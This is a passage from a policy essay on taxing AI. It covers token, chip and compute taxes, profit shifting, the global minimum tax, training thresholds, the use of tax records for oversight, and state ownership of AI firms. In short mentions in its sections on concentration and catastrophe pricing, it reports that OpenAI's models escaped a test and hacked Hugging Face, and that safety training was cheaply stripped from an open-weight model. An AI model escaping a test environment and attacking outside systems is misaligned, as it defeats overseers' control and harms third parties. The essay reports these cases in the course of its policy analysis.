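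Irwin and colleagues argue that this mobility is a reason to tax tokens where customers use them. If governments tax companies or their machines instead, AI companies may run inference in low-tax countries. A token tax charged on the customer's bill removes that incentive. Companies could still move for cheaper power, but the tax revenue would not depend on whether they move.

### Foreign models and open-weight models

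The AI Daily Brief reports David Friedman's claim that a token tax on providers in effect subsidizes foreign inference, because American businesses would send more of their requests to providers abroad. The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey also says a token tax would make foreign models more attractive.

A tax that only American providers pay can push customers toward foreign models. If an American model costs $10 per million tokens and an equally good foreign one costs $10.20, a 3% tax raises the American price to $10.30 and makes the foreign model cheaper. If the tax applies to every model that Americans buy, the foreign one costs $10.51 and the American one remains cheaper.

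The Casar bill appears closer to the second kind. Going by PRIA's summary, its tax on selling access to large models would also cover foreign sellers, though the Treasury would still have to collect the money.

Open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, pose a different problem because a company that runs one itself may pay no seller. Suppose running one costs a company the same per token as buying from an American provider, plus $250,000 a year for an engineer. Avoiding a 3% token tax would cover the engineer's pay once the company's annual AI bill reached $8.3 million, and avoiding a 10% tax would do so at $2.5 million. Self-hosting would therefore save money for large companies but not small ones. The AI Daily Brief also says that big firms could host their own models or negotiate discounts.

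A modest tax may not decide whether customers switch to open-weight models, though. If a leading model costs $25 per million tokens and an open-weight one costs 50 cents, a 3% tax adds 75 cents to a gap of $24.50. Customers who choose the expensive model despite that gap are paying for quality or convenience. Cuban's fixed tax would cause more switching, because it could double the price of a cheap commercial model while leaving open-source ones untaxed.

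Casar's rule for open-weight models closes part of the gap. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar says it applies to companies that use such a model to cut workforce costs, so an insurer that replaced claims staff with a Chinese model on its own servers would owe tax even though it bought no tokens. But it might owe only the 2% charged on the value of tokens, because it would make no payment that could be taxed at 3%. An insurer that used the model to handle more claims with the same staff would owe nothing, so Friedman's objection still holds in that case.

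Irwin and colleagues would avoid much of this by taxing only final use, so a business would gain no tax advantage from running its own model. Finding self-hosted models would still depend on the register of advanced chips they propose.

Chip smuggling shows how hard it would be to maintain such a register. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about where chips go after sale. The smugglers risked prison, a harsher penalty than tax inspectors can usually threaten.

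Evading a chip tax offers a smaller reward than smuggling chips into a country under an export ban. Avoiding a 10% tax on a $30,000 chip saves $3,000, and the buyer may lose the warranty and technical support. Cloud providers with tens of thousands of chips in one building can't easily hide them. Most of the hidden chips would belong to small operators and resellers.

### Collecting from sellers abroad

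A destination tax works only if foreign sellers pay it. Large sellers usually do, because they want to keep selling in the country. OpenAI, for example, has registered for consumption taxes even in small markets. A developer with no local staff, bank account or plans to expand there has less to lose by ignoring a tax bill.

When the customer is a business, the government can require it to report the tax, as under value-added taxes, and check its books. This is harder with households. American states have long required residents to report tax on untaxed purchases from other states, but few people have done so. In 2017, before the Supreme Court let states make distant sellers collect the tax, the Government Accountability Office estimated that states were losing $8 billion to $13 billion a year.

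Governments could also collect the tax through app stores and card networks. The European Union generally makes an app store responsible for the value-added tax on the apps it sells, so the tax authority deals with Apple or Google instead of thousands of developers. An American AI tax could copy this rule. It would then reach a Chinese chatbot's subscriptions if customers bought them through the store, but it would raise nothing from a free chatbot.

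## Whether profits and prices can be shifted on paper

A company can also cut its tax by changing which of its subsidiaries earns the money, or what they charge one another, without moving a data centre or changing anything it sells.

Suppose an American AI company sells subscriptions through a subsidiary in a country that taxes profit at 25%. The subsidiary takes $100 from local customers and spends $60 on staff, marketing and computing, so it owes $10 on a profit of $40. The company then puts the rights to its model in an affiliate in a low-tax country, and the affiliate charges the subsidiary a $35 royalty. The subsidiary's profit falls to $5 and its tax to $1.25, although its customers and computers are the same.

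The royalty makes no difference to a sales tax. A 3% tax on the $100 raises $3 with or without it.

Tax authorities check these payments against the arm's-length rule, which requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed to. The $35 royalty is legitimate if an independent distributor would have paid it.

### A model with no market price

The rule works well for goods such as copper, which unrelated companies trade every day. But developers of leading models don't sell exclusive rights for a country to independent distributors. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology comes closest, but it came with a large investment and a computing contract, so its terms don't reveal a price for the rights alone. Cloud marketplaces that resell a model keep a cut of each sale, which suggests what a subsidiary that only resells should earn, but not which part of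 the group should get the rest.

Hebous and colleagues say this lack of comparable prices affects cross-border services in general, and they cite evidence that companies choose where to hold patents partly for tax reasons. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to follow other technology firms in using tax havens.

Without comparable sales, a tax authority has to forecast what the rights will earn. Suppose they bring in $1 billion next year and 8% more each year after that. They are worth $20 billion today at a discount rate of 13%, but only $10 billion at 18%. Experts can easily differ by five percentage points on the discount rate for an AI business because they disagree about its risk. When trading opened in Anthropic's shares, investors paid 34% more for them than the company had just charged.

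### Facebook, Medtronic, Coca-Cola and Microsoft

American courts have mostly dealt with an earlier step, in which an American parent transfers valuable rights to a foreign affiliate for too little money. In September 2010, Facebook gave its Irish subsidiary the right to use its technology everywhere except the United States and Canada, according to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). In return, the subsidiary agreed to share the cost of future development and to pay for what already existed.

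Facebook valued the existing technology at $6.3 billion, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) valued it at $19.9 billion, and the court settled on $7.8 billion, according to Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins*. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Issues Split Ruling in Facebook* says the judge accepted the IRS's method of valuing the rights by their expected income but rejected key figures the IRS had used. The first year's tax bill was only $1.73 million, but Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* reports that Facebook could have owed as much as $9 billion if the IRS's position had applied to later years.

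The IRS has since tried a rule that suits AI better, the periodic adjustment rule, which lets it revalue shared rights once it can see what they earned. It has used the rule to increase the 2017–2019 income of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Meta calls this a "do-over" of the case it had just fought (Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). Meta is contesting a bill of nearly $16 billion, and Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill* reports that the IRS has asked the Tax Court to uphold the regulations behind it. If the IRS wins, an AI company will gain less from moving a model's rights abroad before anyone knows their value.

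Coca-Cola's case shows how a tax authority can avoid valuing the rights. For years, its foreign affiliates that made drink concentrate kept profit equal to 10% of their sales, plus half of the remaining profit. The IRS instead compared them with independent bottlers, concluded that they should earn only an ordinary manufacturer's profit, and moved about $9 billion of income for 2007 to 2009 to the American parent. The Tax Court agreed in 2020, and an appeals court heard Coca-Cola's challenge on 25 June 2026 (Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*). The company has paid $6 billion and could owe $14 billion more (Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026)).

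A tax authority could compare an AI company's Irish sales affiliate with an independent software reseller. The comparison is weaker if the affiliate helped pay to train the model, because it then took some of the risk and can claim some of the reward.

The courts may also narrow the IRS's powers. In October 2025 an appeals court ruled that the law doesn't necessarily let the IRS move income from a company's overseas units to its American parent (Bloomberg Tax's *3M Case Marks Pathway for Coca-Cola's Transfer Pricing Victory* (2025)). The case was about royalties that Brazilian law restricted, so the ruling may not help a company that chose its own low royalty.

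Thompson Coburn (2025) contrasts the Facebook case with a dispute involving Medtronic, a medical device maker, in which the Tax Court did its own pricing analysis. An appeals court has twice set aside that result. Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that the IRS wanted $28.9 billion, plus penalties and interest, for 2004 to 2013, and said it would contest the claim.

These disputes last far longer than an AI model stays valuable. The Tax Court ruled on Facebook's 2010 agreement 15 years later, but a leading model can lose most of its commercial value within two years.

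### Where AI companies book their sales

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses an Irish company to sell to European business customers. The profit may not stay in Ireland, because an Irish seller can pay most of its revenue to an American parent for the use of the model.

Large American companies divide profit between the United States and the rest of the world in their annual reports, but they don't have to show where a particular product, such as an AI model, earns its profit. Alphabet makes about half of its sales abroad but reported $144.4 billion of American profit for 2025, most of its worldwide total. Google stopped routing royalties through Bermuda around 2020, after Congress lowered the tax on income that companies in the United States earn from foreign customers.

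That lower rate is now 14%, according to RSM's *Global taxation reform*. It applies to an American company's income from selling goods and services, including access to AI models, to foreign customers. Income earned by its foreign subsidiaries is taxed at 12.6%, minus a credit for 90% of the foreign tax they pay. The company therefore owes the United States 12.6% on the income of a subsidiary that pays no foreign tax, and nothing if the subsidiary pays 14% abroad, because 90% of 14% is 12.6%.

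Penn Wharton Budget Model's *OBBBA International Tax Reforms* (2025) notes that neither rate still depends on a formula meant to single out income from intellectual property. Before 2026, the United States exempted a 10% return on the machinery and buildings of foreign subsidiaries, so a foreign data centre with $2 billion of equipment and buildings could earn $200 million a year free of American tax. If it pays no tax abroad, it now owes about $25 million on that income, which makes building overseas a little less attractive.

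Selling a model's rights outright to a foreign affiliate is also less attractive. BDO's *FDII Transformed* reports that gains from selling intellectual property no longer qualify for the 14% rate, so the full 21% rate generally applies.

### The global minimum tax

Since 2024, many countries have applied a 15% minimum tax to multinational groups with revenue above €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

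American groups now face only the domestic top-up taxes under Pillar Two. The other two rules do not apply to them for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, because the United States has minimum taxes of its own, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals from most Pillar Two* (2026). As of 5 January, the United States was the only country whose groups had this exemption (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

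The table returns to the $40 profit and assumes that the group as a whole is profitable.

| Who receives the $35 royalty | Tax in the customers' country | Tax elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the group charges none | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Affiliate in a country that tops tax up to 15% | $1.25 | $5.25 | $6.50 |
| American parent paying 14% | $1.25 | $4.90 | $6.15 |
| American group's affiliate in a country with no profit tax | $1.25 | $4.41 | $5.66 |

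Without any of these rules, the group in the last row would pay only $1.25, so the rules remove about half of the saving from using a tax haven. The customers' country still gets $1.25 in every row with a royalty, because the extra money goes to the affiliate's country or the United States. The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term.

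A group can pay less tax than any company in the table if its American parent is losing money, as OpenAI is. When the subsidiary pays the $35 to the parent, the parent's losses offset the income, so no country taxes it for now.

The minimum tax also allows more relief for data centres than for paper profits. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), governments can offer some tax incentives without triggering a top-up tax. The cap is 5.5% of a group's payroll in the country or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets there, whichever is greater. The illustrative data centre used earlier would depreciate by about $650 million a year, so its cap would be about $36 million. If it made a profit of $360 million, incentives could cut a 15% tax from $54 million to $18 million, or 5% of profit. An affiliate that owns only the rights to a model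 has almost no staff or machinery, so it gets almost none of this relief.

The OECD has promised to review the American exemption by 2029. It will check whether companies are moving their legal home to take advantage of the exemption, and whether profits are growing in low-tax places that have no domestic top-up tax. Wamhoff and colleagues point to bills in Congress that would instead raise American tax on lightly taxed offshore profits.

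### The stalled plan for customers' countries

A formula could give the customers' country more profit to tax without anyone having to price the royalty. Amount A, the stalled part of Pillar One, would apply to groups with revenue above €20 billion. Countries where a group's customers live would share, in proportion to sales, the right to tax a quarter of its worldwide profit above 10% of revenue.

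Suppose an AI company makes a $40 billion profit on $100 billion of sales. Its profit above 10% of revenue is $30 billion, and Amount A would let customers' countries tax a quarter of that, or $7.5 billion. A country with 4% of the sales could tax $300 million of profit, which would raise $75 million at a 25% rate. A 3% tax on the company's sales in that country would raise $120 million. Amount A would currently raise nothing from OpenAI, which has no profit to share, and far more from NVIDIA, which has a 67% operating margin.

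Governments are still negotiating over how to tax the digital economy, and these talks have not yet made it possible for a country to tax a foreign AI company's profits. In May 2026 the G7 finance ministers said they expected an OECD progress report by the end of the year (Bloomberg Tax, *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End*, 2026). In October, the countries in the negotiations asked the OECD to plan further work (Law360, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). At the United Nations, some countries support requiring countries to renegotiate tax treaties to match a new tax convention (Law360, *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*).

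A country could act alone by declaring that an AI company with many local users has a taxable presence there. Hebous and colleagues warn that this may achieve little, because the usual rules assign profit to the places where a company has staff, assets and risks, and it may have none of these in the country. A withholding tax on the royalty is simpler. At 10% it would collect $3.50 of the $35, but tax treaties often reduce or forbid such taxes.

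### Firms that supply themselves

A sales tax applies only when something is sold, and some of the largest AI firms buy little from other companies. Google runs its search engine with its own chips, data centres and models. Amazon also designs AI chips and runs its own models on its own cloud. These firms can owe less than one that buys the same things from outside suppliers, even if they aren't trying to avoid tax.

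In the $100 example, the chipmaker spends $12 making chips and sells them for $30. The cloud provider spends another $20 and sells computing for $60. The table compares this chain with a single company that does everything itself and also sells its service for $100.

| Tax | Separate firms | One firm doing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of chip sales | $3.00 | $1.20, on the manufacturer's charge |
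| 5% of computing sales | $3.00 | $0 |
| 5% of computing sales, with a minimum of cost plus 20% | $3.00 | $1.92 |
| 3% of the final price | $3.00 | $3.00 |

The third row applies a minimum like the one in Wyden's plan. With bought chips, costs are $50, so the minimum is $60, the same as the market price. With in-house chips, costs are $32 and the minimum is $38.40. A rule based on costs therefore still gives a company with cheap chips a lower tax bill. The minimum would be closer to the market price if the company also had to count the cost of designing the chips.

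When a company makes chips for its own use, the best substitute for a sale price is the price of a similar chip on the open market, adjusted for performance. Some in-house chips are now also sold to outside buyers. Anthropic, for example, has ordered racks of Google's chips from Broadcom, which helps Google produce them. A flat charge per chip or per unit of electricity does not require a price.

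The obvious benchmark for computing is what the same provider charges unrelated customers. Big customers negotiate discounts from published prices, so an auditor would have to look at actual contracts.

Model access also has public prices, at least for models that companies sell. But a model company could sell access cheaply to its own reseller, which would then charge customers the full price. If it sold $100 of access to the reseller for $40, a 3% tax on the model company's sales would raise $1.20 instead of $3. Governments can prevent this by taxing the first sale to an unrelated customer. US excise law already lets the IRS substitute a fair price when a manufacturer sells to a related company too cheaply.

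When a company sells AI as part of a larger product, existing accounting rules offer a starting point for working out the AI's share of the revenue. They require companies that sell several things for one price to divide the revenue in proportion to what each would sell for alone. If office software sells for $22 a month, an AI assistant for $12, and the two together for $30, the assistant's share is about $10.59, and a 3% tax on it is about 32 cents. The method gets harder once a company stops selling the parts separately, because the auditor has to estimate a price from rivals' products.

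Internal use, such as Google's programmers writing code with its own model, is the hardest case. A tax authority could value the tokens at the public price, but would depend on Google to count them.

### Computing paid for with shares

Cloud providers also invest in the model companies that rent their computers. Microsoft has reportedly provided part of its investment in OpenAI as cloud credits, which OpenAI can spend only on Microsoft's computing.

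Such deals usually have a price, but the two sides can choose it. Suppose a model company needs computing that would normally cost $1 billion. It pays $600 million and lets the cloud provider buy $900 million of its shares for $500 million. The $400 million discount on the shares makes up for the $400 million discount on the computing, so both companies are as well off as if they had paid full price. But a 5% tax on the provider's reported sales falls from $50 million to $30 million. The provider also replaces $400 million of sales, which would count as income immediately, with a gain on shares that it might not pay tax on until it sells them.

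Governments can tax the market value of everything the provider receives, including discounts on shares. Shares are easy to value when the company is listed, as Anthropic is, but harder when it is not. The value of the computing is also uncertain when the customer is very large, because there may be no contract of similar size signed by anyone without a stake in the company.

If the provider invests cash at a fair price and the model company spends it on computing at a fair price, there is an ordinary sale to tax. The circular flow of money doesn't reduce a sales tax, though critics may dislike it for other reasons.

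### Changing a company's legal home

A company can also change the country where its parent is legally based without moving its staff or computers. Large American companies can't easily do this, because if one merges into a foreign company and its old shareholders own 80% or more of the new parent, the United States generally continues to tax the group as American. At its offer price of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need a foreign partner worth more than $375 billion to bring its shareholders' stake below 80%.

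A start-up can avoid the problem by setting up its parent company abroad before its technology is worth much. It would still owe American tax on its profits from American operations, and any destination tax on its sales to Americans.

A share levy depends more on where the company is legally based, which is why Sanders's bill includes rules against moving abroad. If the levy applies to the parent, a royalty between subsidiaries doesn't reduce the public's stake, because the parent owns both subsidiaries. But a government generally can't order a foreign parent to issue shares under another country's law. It could demand shares in the local subsidiary instead, but a 2% stake in the subsidiary from the first example would be a claim on only $5 of profit before tax, not $40.

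## What each tax does to the concentration and spread of advanced AI

A tax that is lighter on firms with their own chips, or on businesses that run their own models, affects who ends up with the most capable AI. Some people who worry about AI's dangers prefer a few large developers, because a government can inspect a few companies. Others want many, because a few companies that control the best systems could gain power over everyone else.

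A company that runs its model in its own data centres can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and anyone with the files can try to remove its safeguards. In 2023, researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

A few developers may still race one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams can go faster by skipping precautions. In this model, adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, which is an argument for concentration. But the danger also rises when teams can see how far the others have got, and a handful of rivals who hire one another's staff probably know a lot about one another's progress.

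Ownership of advanced AI may become concentrated regardless of what governments do. Growiec and colleagues expect it to be even more unequal than ownership of capital in general, because training a leading model is very expensive and a finished one is easy to copy onto more hardware.

Large developers can also cause harm. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It was clear which company to question, which supports the case for concentration. But California's AI safety law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. One incident can't settle which arrangement is safer, so the rest of this section treats both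 concentration and uncontrolled spread as risks.

### Who gains under a chip or computing tax

As in the $100 example, a percentage tax on chips takes less from companies that design their own. It would therefore give Google an advantage over model companies that rent computing from others. It would also give other large companies another reason to design chips, which few start-ups can afford to do. A flat charge per chip would remove this advantage.

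Taxing purchases of computing has a similar effect, because large firms can build their own data centres to avoid the tax. Faivre and Cen would therefore tax internal use as well, at a fixed amount per unit. They also warn that a tax on all forms of training could lead smaller companies to use models off the shelf instead of adapting them. Those companies would then depend more on the few firms that make the models.

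Training is a fixed cost, so a tax on it takes a larger share of revenue from companies with few sales. If building a competitive model takes $100 million of computing, a 10% tax on computing adds $10 million, however much the company sells.

| Company | Yearly sales | Tax on training | Share of sales | 3% tax on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entrant | $100 million | $10 million | 10% | $3 million |
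| Established developer | $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% | $300 million |

The established developer would also pay tax on the computing it uses to answer customers' requests, which grows with its sales. But the entrant has to pay the $10 million before it has any customers. On this measure, a sales tax burdens new competitors less than a computing tax does.

A computing tax also favours developers who need less computing. If a rival can build an equally good model with $25 million of computing, it pays $2.5 million in tax instead of $10 million. This rewards research into efficient training, which could eventually help many more developers build capable models, including developers that no government monitors, even if the tax was meant to slow advanced AI.

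Developers abroad would not owe the tax, and as explained earlier, an American chip tax could make chips cheaper for them. This advantage matters most to people who want American companies to stay ahead or who trust American regulators more than foreign ones.

All of these effects are predictions from theory, since no government has taxed AI computing broadly. They are also small at low tax rates. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a 10% tax would delay the date users can afford that level by about two weeks, and a 100% tax by about three months.

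### Token taxes and open-weight models

A token tax that exempts self-hosted models instead pushes AI towards wider and less visible use. At the prices assumed earlier, a company that spent more than about $8.3 million a year on AI could avoid a 3% tax and save money by running an open-weight model itself. Its requests would no longer pass through a provider that watches for misuse.

The companies that move would mostly be banks, insurers and retailers trying to cut costs. Criminals who want to avoid monitoring already have a reason to run open-weight models, and a 3% tax would hardly change that. The tax would probably weaken oversight of accidents more than oversight of crime. If a bank's AI agents misbehaved, no outside provider would see the same fault at several customers.

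Open-weight developers wouldn't receive any money from the tax, but they would gain users, and more firms would learn to run their models. Cuban's exemption for open-source models would strengthen this effect. Legislators who see open-weight models as a check on the big companies may welcome that, but those who want to limit dangerous models could end up encouraging their use by accident.

A tax only on final use largely avoids the problem, because businesses would owe nothing either way and households rarely run large models at home.

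### Sheltering small developers

Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only above a revenue threshold, to avoid holding back small domestic firms. The Sanders levy likewise applies only to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. Such thresholds offset some of the advantages of size.

However, receipts don't reliably show how capable a company's models are. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a very capable model with sales far below $200 million, and so could an open-weight developer that gave its best model away. A receipts threshold helps competition, but it isn't a reliable way for legislators to identify dangerous developers.

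Large companies will also try to influence where the thresholds fall. Faivre and Cen warn that well-funded AI firms could obtain narrow tax bases and exemptions that protect them from newer rivals. They cite research linking corporate lobbying with lower effective tax rates, although that research does not concern AI taxes.

The usual alternative is a threshold based on the computing used in training. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law applies to models above 10²⁶, and Sanders's bill uses 10²⁵.

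Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says that the figure includes the later stages of training and quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less". A tax on each training run above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of these models.

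A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. Having some models below the threshold matters less under a tax on companies than under a tax on individual runs. If one large model is enough to make a company taxable, as in Sanders's bill, the company stays taxable even if its other models are smaller.

Sanders's bill would also adjust its threshold every year to keep pace with better training methods. If those methods improved fourfold a year, the threshold would fall from 10²⁵ operations to about 6 × 10²³ after two years. At $2.28 per chip-hour, the average price in the illustrative data centre, and with chips running at full speed, a run at the threshold would cost about $6.3 million at first and $400,000 two years later. Many universities could afford the later price. The $200 million receipts test would still exempt them from the levy, but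 a tax based on computing alone would soon apply to them.

At the same price and speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $63 million, or about $190 million if the chips ran at a third of their full speed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI. A threshold based on a company's total computing spending would therefore easily catch Anthropic, even though many of its individual training runs are small. But it would also catch film-streaming services and drug companies.

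A narrower option is to count only the computing a company uses for research and development. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a tax led a company to use 10% less computing for research, with the same labour, progress would slow by about 4.6%. Tadepalli argues that growth in computing explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this favours rules aimed at research computing. The exponents are assumptions, though. A company could also reduce a tax on research computing by describing experiments as customer service, so enforcement would take detailed records.

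Another possible trigger is how well a model performs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code. A company could therefore keep a model's pretraining loss high enough to avoid the tax and add dangerous skills afterwards.

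### Tax records as an oversight tool

Even a poorly targeted tax could give safety regulators information they don't have now. To collect the tax, governments need to know who has the chips, where the data centres are and who buys the services.

| Tax record | What a safety regulator could learn | What the record would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of installed chips | Who could carry out a large training run | What the chips are doing |
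| Data centre electricity bills | Where large sites are and how hard they work | Whose models are running there |
| Cloud providers' usage logs | How much training each customer does | Companies with their own data centres |
| Reports of large AI purchases | Which businesses depend on which sellers | Open-weight models and internal use |
| Returns for a sales tax | How widely customers use a company's models | Models the company hasn't released |

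Inspectors would learn more from comparing records than from any single record. The illustrative data centre needs 100 megawatts for 60,000 chips. If customs records show that a company imported 120,000 of these chips, but its only declared site draws 100 megawatts, an inspector should ask where the other 60,000 are.

Reports from third parties are the most useful. The IRS has estimated that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when an employer both reports it and withholds tax, but 55% when hardly anyone else reports it. For AI, the third party would be a chip seller, a utility or a customer. The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill would require any business that buys more than roughly $30 million of AI a year to report how much it bought and from whom.

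Tax records would often arrive too late to prevent a dangerous training run. At full speed, 100,000 chips can complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, which is shorter than a monthly electricity billing period. The records would help regulators find developers and check their statements afterwards, but regulators could stop a dangerous run only if developers were required to notify the government beforehand.

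American law also generally bars the IRS from giving a company's tax return to another agency unless Congress has written an exception. Faivre and Cen point out that tax bills can avoid the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement through a process called reconciliation. However, Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so senators could object to a duty to report training runs even if the tax in the same bill passed easily.

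A tax can also make safety records worse by giving companies a reason to hide information. If registering a chip costs $600 a year, some owners won't register it. A free register with penalties for omitting chips would be better for safety. Regulators should also keep the details from rival developers, since in the race model, teams become more reckless when they know one another's progress.

Taxes on data centres and chips produce the best records for safety oversight, but they also give companies a reason to build in other countries, where domestic inspectors can't monitor training runs. A tax on sales to domestic customers doesn't drive computing abroad, but governments learn little about training from it. They could combine a sales tax with a duty to report chips and large data centres, and charge no fee for reporting.

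AI companies have begun to publish some of this information themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. Tax records could help confirm the first measure but would be almost no help in checking the other two, which matter at least as much for safety.

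### The cost of safety research

A tax on all computing also applies to people trying to make AI safer. A university group that spends $2 million a year on computing would pay $200,000 at a 10% rate, enough to employ a researcher. The tax would burden outside groups more than large developers, so it could leave more safety research to the companies whose models need checking.

A tax credit could offset the cost, but it would have to be refundable because universities and charities usually owe no income tax. Deciding which research qualifies would be harder, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, improves both safety and the product.

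Companies relabel spending when a tax break depends on it. When China offered lower corporate tax to firms that spent enough on research, economists estimated that about a quarter of the increase in reported research was other spending relabelled as research. The government could more simply limit the credit to organisations that don't sell AI, or give them computing time directly.

Faivre and Cen also discuss lower taxes for companies whose models do well in safety tests, but warn that companies may pass the tests without reducing the risk much. With a 3% revenue tax at stake, a company of Anthropic's size could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter on passing the tests and still save money.

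### Putting a price on catastrophe

A corrective tax charges people for the harm they impose on others. Faivre and Cen apply the idea to catastrophic risk. AI companies keep the gains from building more powerful models, while the risk of disaster falls on everyone, including future generations. A tax equal to the expected harm would make a company consider that harm when deciding whether to train a model.

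A tax has an advantage over lawsuits because the government collects it before any harm occurs. A catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay, and might leave nobody to sue.

The right rate is hard to set. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If a training run has a one in a billion chance of killing them all, the tax should be $3.4 million, or about 5% of the cost of the $63 million run described earlier. If the chance is one in a million, the tax should be $3.4 billion, or 54 times the cost of the run. Nobody can reliably tell these two cases apart, so it is unclear whether the tax should be a modest fee or large enough to amount to a ban. This uncertainty does less damage to Jones's argument about how much to spend on safety, which only requires the total risk to be large.

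The danger also doesn't rise in proportion to anything a tax office can count. A million tokens might help a student write an essay or a criminal make a virus. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test, and a tax on sales would have collected nothing from that hack. A thief who copied a model's files would also pay no tax on using them.

Even a well-chosen price could make people feel entitled to cause harm. In a study Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who arrived late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy, and they continued to do so after the fines ended. Companies may not respond as parents do, but Faivre and Cen similarly worry that AI firms would treat a tax as permission.

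Since Martin Weitzman compared prices with limits in 1974, economists have generally preferred limits when harm rises steeply past some point, because a price set slightly too low could be disastrous. If AI becomes much more dangerous beyond some level of ability, a rule against crossing that level protects people better than a tax on crossing it. Pachocki's proposed limits follow this logic.

A tax is better suited to paying for the people who enforce such limits. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. A levy of 0.01% on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $100 billion a year would raise $10 million. Tobacco companies already pay fees towards their own regulation. The rate only has to cover the cost of inspectors, which a government can estimate far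 more easily than the chance of a catastrophe.

### When the state is both owner and regulator

Public ownership could give the government a say in decisions that tax rates cannot influence. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". With half the votes, the commission he proposes could oppose a risky training run or the release of a dangerous model. Its directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

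However, the bill's ban on coordinating competing companies could prevent the most useful kind of caution, a joint pause by several developers. If one developer pauses and its rivals continue, it loses customers and the risk remains. A vote to require a joint pause would arguably break the ban. The ban has a good purpose, since an owner of every AI company could otherwise fix their prices, but Congress could add an exception for safety measures that the commission announces publicly.

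The commission would also concentrate power, because its seven members would have a say in every large American AI company, including the chipmakers. The bill limits the president's power to remove them, but the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections since 2020. If a president could dismiss them at will, the bill would give the White House more influence over advanced AI than any company has today.

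The money also gives the government a reason to resist a pause. If a pause cut AI companies' share prices by 30%, the yearly payment of about $1,000 a person would fall by about $300.

Nobody has tried this with AI, but the Groningen gas field offers relevant evidence from another industry. The Dutch state received about €363 billion from the field through taxes and its share of the profits. In August 2012, an earthquake caused by the extraction damaged homes. The state's mining inspectorate advised in January 2013 that production should fall as quickly as realistically possible, but the field produced more gas that year than in 2012. Extraction did not end until October 2023. Earlier that year, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities and the gas companies had systematically ignored residents' interests.

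American regulators have had similar conflicts of interest. Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service both collected oil royalties and policed the safety of offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers, the government divided these jobs among separate agencies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them.

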